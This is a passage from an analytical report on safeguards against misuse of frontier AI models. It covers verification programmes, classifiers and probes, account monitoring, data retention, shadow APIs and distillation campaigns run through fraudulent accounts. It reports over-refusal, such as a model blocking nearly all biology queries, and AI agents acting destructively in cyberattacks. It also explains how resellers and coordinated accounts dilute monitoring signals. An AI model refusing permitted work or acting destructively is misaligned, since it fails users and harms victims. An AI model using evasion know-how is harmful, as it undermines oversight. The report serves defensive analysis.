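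The terms put much of the responsibility on the customer. The customer must name someone to watch for misuse by its own staff, and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party claims damages because someone used the access in breach of the terms. This gives the customer a strong reason to supervise its researchers. It could also deter a small nonprofit that can't afford the risk, much as the threat of fines leads banks to avoid small charities.

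The second route is GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for selected US companies and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Companies originally had to do research with a clear public benefit, have proper controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure environments, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*.

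GPT-Rosalind now has two tiers. Discovery supports everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research gives access to stronger models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says Discovery has stricter monitoring than Research. This makes sense if Research customers have passed a tougher check, although a mistake in that check would do more damage. US university laboratories can apply through an academic plan, with the senior scientist leading the application, but approval of one laboratory doesn't extend to the rest of the university.

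Anthropic is further behind. In August 2026 it was still sending dual-use biology requests, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that this made Fable unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development, and promised trusted access for biologists. In September, IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described an invite-only Life Sciences Verification Program through which vetted researchers could seek reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* said that some projects in the grant scheme might also qualify for exemptions. The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber safeguards, so it does not help biologists.

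The difference between the two fields is reasonable in one respect, because an institutional requirement excludes fewer legitimate biologists than it would security researchers. A security researcher can do useful work alone on a laptop, but a biologist usually needs a laboratory to test a design, and most laboratories belong to an institution. The requirement still excludes some legitimate biologists, including those between jobs and computational biologists who work independently.

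### The "Know Your Scientist" proposal

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal based on institutional vouching. It covers specialised biological tools, such as protein design models, and the companies that host them. Software cannot reliably predict whether a new protein would be dangerous, so Feldman and colleagues argue that hosts should rely less on judging each design and more on knowing who asked for it.

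One proposal has three layers of checks. In the first, a researcher applies through a university, company laboratory or other research institution, which confirms the person's identity, role and purpose. The model's host keeps a list of institutions whose confirmation it accepts, and requires more of them for riskier models. A small protein model might need only modest oversight, while a model that can design whole genomes might be available to very few institutions. Hosts would also refuse anyone on government sanctions lists or convicted under biological weapons laws.

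The second layer screens what the model produces. Software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions, and the host can withhold a suspicious result until a person has reviewed it. A vaccine researcher who generates something resembling an influenza protein would pass this review, because the result fits their declared purpose. The same result from someone who had said they were analysing mitochondrial genomes would lead to closer scrutiny.

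The third layer looks for patterns over time, such as repeated flagged results or activity that doesn't match the declared research. A person, not software, would decide whether to suspend anyone. A host could cut off an institution that repeatedly vouched for problematic users. Hosts would also share a list of those they had excluded so that a banned user could not move to a competitor.

Feldman and colleagues say that this would need "no new legislation or regulatory mandates". That is true for a single host, which can already impose the first layer through its terms of service. OpenAI's biology terms do something similar by making an organisation responsible for its researchers. But the full scheme depends on every important host taking part. Voluntary screening in DNA synthesis covered most of the market but only a minority of suppliers, which suggests that some hosts would not take part.

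The shared exclusion list is also harder to set up without legal support. The paper compares it with information sharing among banks, which use reporting systems and other authorised channels. If AI companies ran a list without similar authorisation, people listed by mistake could sue them, and competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing on whom to refuse.

The paper's other precedents also rest on law. In the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls dangerous pathogens in US laboratories, institutions manage daily access, but federal law specifies which pathogens are covered and who is barred from access to them. The Department of Justice also assesses individuals. The program is evidence that institutions can carry out legally required checks, but little evidence that they would do so voluntarily.

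Open-weight models are the largest obstacle. Feldman and colleagues say the framework can work only if developers do not release the tools openly. They suggest that the government could discourage such releases through funding conditions or export controls, and could require institutions that receive research grants to vet their researchers. They think existing powers would probably be enough for the grant condition. But a condition on federal money is a mandate for any university that depends on it. So although the claim about legislation is plausible for a first version, the claim about mandates does not hold up for a version that closes the main gaps.

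Researchers without an institution would need one to sponsor them. The sponsor would vet the researcher, supervise the work and lose standing with hosts if anything went wrong. It would bear this risk for somebody it doesn't employ, and the paper identifies no benefit that would justify it. Many institutions would probably sponsor only people they already knew.

Feldman and colleagues also suggest treating an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a signal of risk. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because a university might refuse for reasons unrelated to the applicant, such as the cost of supervision or advice from its lawyers. Applicants without connections would be penalised twice, first by having no sponsor and then by being treated as a risk. The paper leaves each host to decide how to handle appeals. Under a better rule, hosts would ignore refusals unless the institution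 raised a specific concern, and independent researchers could apply directly for the less risky models.

The paper acknowledges that a wealthy state could create a front institution and that a genuine employee could misuse access slowly and carefully. It predicts that the scheme will work mainly against lone actors. This narrower aim is sensible because lone actors are the least likely to find a reputable institution willing to take the blame.

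### What each kind of proof shows

All these programmes combine several kinds of evidence because each answers a different question, and none directly reveals what someone intends to do.

| Proof | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passport and live selfie | A real, named person opened the account | Why they want access |
| Business registration | The firm legally exists | Whether it does the work it claims to do |
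| CVE credit | The firm or person helped to find a real flaw | What they would do with the next one |
| Client reference or test report | Somebody has commissioned legitimate work from them | Whether the next job will be authorised |
| Institutional vouching | An institution accepts some responsibility | How carefully it checked |
| Attestation of security controls | The applicant has made a formal promise | Whether the controls exist |

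Customers who have given their real names have more reason to fear the police if they misuse the service. But most people who will commit a first crime have a valid passport, so checking passports does little to distinguish them from other customers.

A professional record is better evidence of purpose because it takes years to build and outsiders can check it. Someone who wants help with a single attack is unlikely to spend two years finding and reporting flaws first. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

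Requiring a track record would put newcomers at a disadvantage to people who started their careers before the restrictions. A self-taught student may have no certificates, clients or published discoveries, and may need the better model to make a first discovery. Anthropic avoids this problem in Defense Access by accepting an identity check and a description of the work, so its most open tier relies on its weakest evidence. This is defensible only if the tier continues to block the most dangerous techniques and the monitoring works.

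Anthropic could ease the problem by letting newcomers earn trust. A year of legitimate use under Defense Access would be direct evidence of how a customer uses the access they're given, and Anthropic already has the records. At present, an individual with that history still can't move up without joining or founding an organisation.

Attestations deserve the most suspicion. Applicants for Red Team Access attest to background checks and network controls, but Anthropic's rules do not mention an inspection. The US government relied on a similar promise from DNA companies in 2024 and has since decided to test the companies instead. An AI company could similarly audit a small random sample of approved organisations each year.

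### How many people these programmes admit

Published figures are scarce. In April 2026, OpenAI said it was expanding its cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) listed 17 participating companies, most of them large banks or technology and security firms. Anthropic gave roughly 50 initial partners access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and announced about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic said the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, which suggests that giving defenders access can bring large benefits.

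Neither company has published how many people applied, how many it refused or how many verified users later abused their access. The only hint about demand for Anthropic's new tiers is its warning that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks. Without figures on abuse, outsiders cannot tell whether the checks keep malicious people out or whether few such people apply.

In a simplified example, 10 malicious people apply for a permissive model and the check stops 8 of them. Each person makes 100 advanced requests, and the models complete them at the rates OpenAI measured, 1.5% for the public version and 95% for the permissive one. The 10 people would get 15 answers if everyone had only the public model, and 950 if everyone had the permissive one. With the programme, the 2 who passed would get 190 answers and the other 8 would get 12 from the public model, for a total of 202.

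The programme is therefore much safer than an open release but riskier than refusing everyone, so its benefit to honest defenders has to justify the added risk. If the company monitored the two approved accounts and closed each after 10 requests, the total would fall from 202 to 31. Rejecting 9 people instead of 8 during screening, with no monitoring, would reduce it only to about 109.

The numbers of people and requests are invented, and some answers are more harmful than others. A cyberattack usually takes many steps, so closing an account partway through can prevent much of the damage. In biology, a single answer might be enough to enable serious harm, which is a good reason for stricter checks before granting access.

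## Screening requests and watching accounts over time

An identity check happens once, but a customer may send thousands of requests afterwards, and most users of a public model have only had to log in. AI services therefore keep examining what people ask. Software decides within seconds whether to answer each request, and a slower review looks at an account's activity over days or weeks.

### How a service decides on one request

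A classifier is a program that labels text, often an AI model much smaller than the one it protects. It reads the request, the answer or both, and scores how likely the exchange is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the service blocks the answer or sends the request elsewhere.

Anthropic trains its classifiers on conversations that an AI model generates from written rules about what Claude may help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most strictly controlled chemicals.

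*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's newer system, which screens conversations in two steps because running a capable classifier on all of them takes a lot of computation. In the first step, a probe checks Claude's activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each word, while Claude writes an answer. Claude computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Its score is a running average, which keeps one alarming word in a harmless answer from triggering a block.

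If the probe's score is high, a classifier built from a small Claude model reads both sides of the conversation. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. A fast classifier decides only whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some riskier uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations and pauses the answer if they look suspicious.

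The hardest decision is where to set the threshold. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing
- low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning public systems
- benign work, such as installing security updates

For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wants to block the first two groups and allow most of the rest. But a classifier cannot sort every request correctly, so Anthropic sets the threshold low enough to block many low-risk requests and some benign ones too. It calls this extra range of blocked requests the "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

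### Published block rates and costs

The first version of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, released in early 2025, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4% in testing. The classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

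A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared an updated version of that system with three newer designs.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the older system | Real queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
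| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Anthropic tried the last design for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every million queries, the probe would pass about 55,000 to the classifier, and the system would refuse about 500. Because the classifier clears about 99% of the queries the probe flags, the probe can be oversensitive without annoying many users.

The drop in cost is the clearest improvement. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% fall, but that compares it with the 0.38% from 2025, which came from a small sample of conversations. Measured the same way as the new system, the older one refused 0.073% of queries, so the fall was about a third. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, which is encouraging, but a second would have doubled the rate.

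Anthropic's broader filters on its most capable models interrupt far more people. Anthropic gave up a good deal of precision in the safeguards for Fable 5. When it launched the model in June 2026, it said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A week earlier, it had written that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for the general release of a model with such strong cyber abilities, and that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge.

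The average also does not show how much the blocks varied by subject. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries, so a biology student would have run into the safeguards constantly, while a programmer might never have noticed them. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, in which a weaker Claude model answered whatever Fable 5 refused. Counting those refusals as failures barely changed Fable 5's overall score, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%.

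In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Users could now get help with everyday tasks such as interpreting lab results. Anthropic still meant to block dual-use biology, so the size of the cut implies that most of the requests diverted earlier were ones it considered acceptable.

Anthropic made a similar correction in cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own test while blocking significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's did. They still blocked more than the safeguards on the less capable Claude Opus 5. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which are often all an attacker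 has.

SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards on by sending them harmful and harmless biology requests.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed | 99.0% | 95.3% |

Astra let through about half as many harmful requests as its predecessor but wrongly refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. It still answered about one harmful request in six, though SecureBio had noted in its assessment of Sol that such answers vary in risk. SecureBio chose the prompts, so the results don't show how often either mistake happens in ordinary use.

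In OpenAI's own tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates that a flaw is real) under the normal cyber safeguards. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier of OpenAI's trusted access programme, which loosens the safeguards for defensive work but keeps monitoring and some blocks. Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in OpenAI's separate test of advanced cyber tasks. The normal safeguards evidently stop most requests for proof-of-concept exploits, but defenders need such code to decide which flaws to fix first.

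### From a flagged request to a closed account

Blocking a request does not stop someone from asking again. When an account's activity passes a set level of risk, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review and sometimes has a person look at it. It considers signs of malicious intent and whether the requests are escalating. Depending on the result, it can:

- watch the account more closely
- block a wider range of requests
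- invite the user to apply for trusted access
- remove access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities
- suspend or ban the account

The invitation makes sense for professional penetration testers, whose ordinary work may set off the monitors. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow stricter rules for accounts the company considers high-risk. Under these rules, the model refuses most dual-use cyber requests, so OpenAI can restrict a customer it has doubts about without banning them.

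Human reviewers can catch a classifier's mistakes, but they have to read private conversations to do it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company's staff cannot read business customers' stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged something. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

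### Why patterns require stored data

Some misuse is visible only across several requests. It is unremarkable for a customer to ask how a hospital's staff log in from home, how to sort a large set of patient records, or how to word a firm demand for payment. If all three questions come from one account in the same week, they start to look like extortion.

Even a simple count of flags can help distinguish malicious customers from honest ones. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of an honest customer's requests and 10% of a malicious customer's. Each request from the malicious customer is 10 times as likely to be flagged, but a single flag is weak evidence if nearly all customers are honest. Over 40 requests, the malicious customer has a 58% chance of at least four flags and the honest customer has a 0.07% chance, so this result is about 840 times as likely for the malicious customer.

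These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that all honest customers set off the classifier equally often. A toxicologist may set it off every day, so the count works best when the service knows something about the customer's job. The count also fails if the 40 requests come from 10 accounts that the service cannot link.

A service can count flags by keeping only the scores, but it needs the text of requests to notice that three harmless-looking ones add up to extortion, because none of the three would have received a high score. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues for storage on this basis, saying that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over sessions and accounts, so analysing each exchange and immediately discarding it is insufficient.

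Monitoring helps more when the harm requires many steps. OpenAI is less worried about one dangerous biology answer slipping through because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with problems specific to their own work, which would give the service many chances to notice. OpenAI calls this a hypothesis, and it is more plausible for a novice trying to make a known pathogen than for an expert who lacks one piece of information. Monitoring might catch the expert only after the damage was done.

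### Customers who want nothing kept

Many businesses buy AI under a promise of zero data retention, meaning the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic ended that option for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when it began requiring 30 days of storage for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including when customers reached them through a cloud marketplace. The conflict between zero retention and required storage mainly concerns businesses. Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations, and OpenAI's zero-retention promise never covered its consumer plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out.

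The customers objected for both legal and practical reasons. Law firms hold privileged documents, and drug companies hold safety reports that only certain people may see. A company that lets another business store its data may have to notify all its own customers and amend their contracts.

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) presents as a way to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's data retention requirement. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it said it had designed with more than 100 customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the announcement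 as a retreat after pushback from businesses.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, if it chooses | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form with the customer holding the keys |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer in full, while OpenAI learns only the type and severity |
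| Who can read flagged text | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, unless they share it |

Both compromises work well when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a bank's API key, the bank's security team will want to know and is well placed to investigate. Both compromises are much weaker against a customer who is misusing the model, because a front company would receive the alerts about itself. OpenAI's version handles this case somewhat better, since OpenAI can act on the type and severity of an alert. But it would have to decide without reading the text, which makes a false alarm hard to recognise. Neither announcement explains how the system would connect activity spread across two customers.

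Reserving no-retention arrangements for established organisations could reduce the problem. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready, only eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention, for their own internal applications. Anthropic still checks each request with classifiers and can withdraw the arrangement if someone misuses it. However, Anthropic had justified retention partly because thieves steal business customers' credentials, and it is now waiving retention for some of the businesses that thieves would most like to impersonate.

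The privacy claims also need outside checking. OpenAI had not published the technical details when it announced its system, and The Next Web noted that nobody outside the company could confirm that the system traced patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the text. OpenAI promised a technical paper, but an independent audit would be better evidence, because a paper can describe a sound design without showing that the company built it.

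### What monitoring has caught

In September 2026 Anthropic reported "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over the previous few months. The attempts ranged from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of which involved AI agents acting destructively on their own. Some also involved credentials stolen from business customers. Anthropic gave no totals and did not say how far the attempts got.

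Two cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 are more informative. In August, it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to detect similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

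In both cases, Anthropic stopped the operation only after the first break-ins. Monitoring probably reduced the harm and gave investigators evidence, much as banks' records do.

Such reports cover only what a company found. If a company announces that it banned 20 groups, readers can't tell whether it caught 20 out of 22 or 20 out of 2,000. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have reason to favor dramatic operations they shut down over ones they noticed too late.

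Internal tests have a related weakness. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators want it to catch, and artificial examples of behaviour not yet seen in use. This mixture is reasonable, but it leaves out any kind of misuse that nobody at OpenAI has noticed or imagined.

Outsiders could estimate how much misuse a service misses in two ways. Researchers could run an undercover test like the shell-company experiment, imitating known patterns of misuse and recording how many the service detected. When police find that a suspect used an AI service, they could also ask whether the service had already flagged the account. Even a few dozen such cases would give a rough detection rate, which success stories alone can't provide.

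### Sharing warnings with authorities and competitors

US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible abuse so that staff can review and report them, even for customers with zero data retention. The reporting duty shows that a legislature can make exceptions to privacy promises for a narrow and serious category of content.

Companies have much more discretion over other suspicious customers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents, but a customer asking worrying questions does not by itself count as one. If an AI service bans someone who seems to be planning a cyberattack, it can generally decide whether to tell the police. Banks must report suspicious customers to the authorities, and US screeners of DNA orders will soon have to do the same.

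Warnings between competitors are also mostly voluntary. Companies can share details of a weakness in a safeguard more easily than a customer's name, because the weakness involves nobody's private data. But companies and governments have lacked a common way to describe how serious a weakness is. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. If other developers adopted the scale, a government would know that two companies reporting a "level 3" meant roughly the same thing.

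A shared scale would not help with a banned customer who opens an account elsewhere. Companies would need something like the shared exclusion list that Feldman and colleagues proposed, which would be hard to set up without legal protection. The new privacy arrangements make this harder. If only the customer can read the flagged text, the AI company can pass on little more than the type and severity of an alert, and the customer would have to volunteer any fuller report.

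## Resellers, false accounts and stolen credentials

A company that bans a customer can warn others only if it knows who the customer was. When a customer resells its access, the developer sees the reseller's account, and the reseller may know its buyers only by their payments. False accounts and stolen passwords create a similar problem because the developer's records describe someone other than the actual user.

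Resale also hides patterns of misuse. Suppose again that a classifier flags 1% of honest requests and 10% of malicious ones. Forty malicious requests from one person's account would produce about 4 flags, ten times as many as 40 honest requests would. If a reseller sends the same 40 requests through an account that also carries 4,000 honest ones, the developer sees about 44 flags instead of 40, and chance alone often changes the total by more than 4.

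An honest reseller can restore the pattern of each user's requests by attaching a code for that user to them, which OpenAI and OpenRouter both support. A reseller without permission has good reason not to, because the codes would show that it was reselling.

### Rules for permitted resale

Anthropic has published unusually detailed rules on resale for its Cyber Verification Program. Approval normally covers only work on the customer's own systems. A firm that wants to use its access to serve clients needs separate approval for each service or product, and Anthropic classifies these services and products by how directly the client interacts with the model.

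| Type of offering | What the client gets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, with no access to Claude or its raw output | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | A defensive tool built on Claude, with no way to direct the model or see its raw output | Open to applications for Defense Access, if the firm accepts data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Anything else, such as a tool that lets the client prompt the model | Not yet available |

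The firm has to name a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the application. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, and it can remove a firm that serves clients without approval.

These rules avoid the problem of unknown end users by keeping end users away from the model. A client that only receives a reviewed report on its network can't ask Claude for ransomware. But the rules also prevent a start-up, for now, from selling penetration testers a chatbot with loosened safeguards, even if it has checked every tester. Ordinary apps built on Claude are unaffected because they keep the normal safeguards.

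Customers who reach Claude through a cloud marketplace still have to verify with Anthropic. A customer of Microsoft Foundry or Google Cloud, for example, signs in to Anthropic's portal, proves that it administers the cloud account and links the two. On one of Google's services, the customer also has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model. Customers of other companies' platforms get an enrolment link from the platform, but they can't apply for the highest tier.

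This is a good way to handle resale, because the developer checks the end customer directly while the marketplace continues to bill them. It would be far too slow for ordinary access, where the developer still relies on the marketplace or router to deal with its own customers.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers, which has not become law, would also require US cloud companies to police their foreign resellers. A cloud company would certify each reseller's written programme for identifying customers every year, and give the department a copy within ten days if asked. If it had evidence that a reseller was not following its programme, the company would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

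The 30-day limit is the most useful part, since a cloud company might otherwise be slow to drop a reseller that brings in a lot of money. The rest depends heavily on paperwork, and TD Bank's programme looked adequate on paper while trillions of dollars went unmonitored. The clause applies to resellers that a cloud company contracts with, enables or otherwise allows, so a seller who hides the reselling would be outside it until someone noticed.

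### The audit of shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic audit of shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that sell access to closed models. Its definition covers only services that sell access on their own credentials, serve regions that the developer does not, and do not disclose their source. This excludes OpenRouter, which discloses where it sends requests, and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which is a publicly documented channel.

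The researchers found the services through published research, starting with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 AI conferences. Of these, 92 used language model APIs, and 21 of the 92 connected to at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other projects that used the shadow APIs' addresses. They found more services in those projects and repeated the search until they found no new ones.

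The researchers identified 17 services and 187 papers that had used them. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of the services, and only one service had a valid company registration in China. Four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing. A developer that wanted to warn one of these sellers about a dangerous customer would often have no company to contact.

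A search that starts from research code will miss services that mainly serve businesses or criminals, so the full market is certainly larger. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) describes servers that help these users hide their identity from US AI companies. The article's summary gives a lower figure than its headline, over 10,800 AI relay servers. Both figures are much larger than 17, although one seller can run many servers.

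### Who buys unofficial access

Many of the buyers are researchers with harmless purposes. OpenAI does not serve China, Russia or Iran. Official prices can be too high for a student or a small laboratory, and some people have no accepted way to pay. Most of the researchers who wrote the 187 papers worked at institutions in places such as China, where access to some closed models is restricted. Zhang and colleagues object when researchers attribute results to a named model but cannot show that it produced them. They do not treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself.

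Regional bans therefore send honest researchers to the same sellers that a malicious customer might use, which gives those sellers steady income and a large volume of innocent requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers offer academic prices and sponsored access where export rules allow. Researchers in restricted regions could also work with co-authors elsewhere who run the official queries. These measures would draw some honest customers away from the shadow market and make the remaining suspicious traffic easier to recognise.

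Buyers do not always get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all. They sent each endpoint a set of questions meant to reveal a model's characteristic style, then compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed this check, and another three matched the right model but with unusually large differences.

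Five of the failures were on one service, four on another and two on the third. On two services, a model sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled a small open-weight model from the GLM family. But in four of the eleven failures, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same developer, so a mismatch does not always mean the buyer got something worse. The method identified the model correctly 96% of the time on test endpoints the researchers had built. Its results don't cover the other 14 services.

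A shadow service could pass the identity check and still perform worse than the official API. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through the official API but about 37% through each of the three shadow services, all of which passed the identity check for that model. The researchers suspect that the sellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A service's price did not predict how much accuracy it lost.

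If a seller secretly answers with a different model, the request never reaches the developer of the advertised model, so that developer's filters and monitoring cannot catch misuse. Substitution can also mislead safety researchers. In one test of jailbreaks, the official Gemini model received a harmfulness score of 0.90, while the three shadow versions scored around 0.67. A researcher who relied on a shadow API would have concluded that the official model was safer than it is.

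The audit tested what the sellers delivered but not whether they asked buyers to identify themselves. Finding that out would require an undercover test like the shell-company experiment.

### The copying campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, which here means training their own models on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's regional restrictions barred the laboratories from buying access directly, so they used resellers. One reseller ran a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

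| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it mainly wanted | Evidence Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading of other answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis and use of tools | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

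The exchanges average about 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The content was often ordinary too. Anthropic published an approximation of one common prompt, which asked Claude to act as a careful data analyst. The prompt became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Limits on individual accounts and filters on individual requests would have missed this pattern.

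Anthropic says it attributed all three campaigns with high confidence, in some cases because other companies had seen the same people on their platforms. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

In response, Anthropic built tools to detect coordinated accounts and began sharing technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. These routes exist to help people with little money or a short track record, so the stricter checks also burden legitimate students and new companies.

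### Later accusations

The copying continued despite the new defences. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic said that people linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba had used about 25,000 false accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The Taiwanese news site 台灣產經新聞網 reported the letter's contents in *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). In September, Anthropic gave a much higher figure of over 151 million exchanges between May and July. This traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

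The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together. The accounts in the June letter averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, which looks like ordinary work, but the September figures imply up to about 850 a day per account at the peak. A fairly simple usage limit might catch that.

In September Anthropic also alleged that Chinese laboratories had passed their customers' prompts to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as their own. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reported the company's claim that this had exposed sensitive military and government data. If the allegation is true, customers who thought they were using a Chinese model were sending their text to an American company that did not know whose text it was. This would be the reverse of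 what Zhang and colleagues found.

Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the cases, a copying campaign, involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Stricter safeguards on those models may be part of the reason, but Fable was on sale for less than three months of the period, and Anthropic says it chose the cases because they were notable, not typical.

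### The replies and the evidence

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper covered the June letter. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to hold back China's progress.

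Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and says AI developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, described the accusations as part of a long debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard practice. The accounts are a clearer issue, which Tian's defence of distillation does not address. If Anthropic is right that people opened thousands of accounts under false pretences, those people broke its terms whatever they did with the answers.

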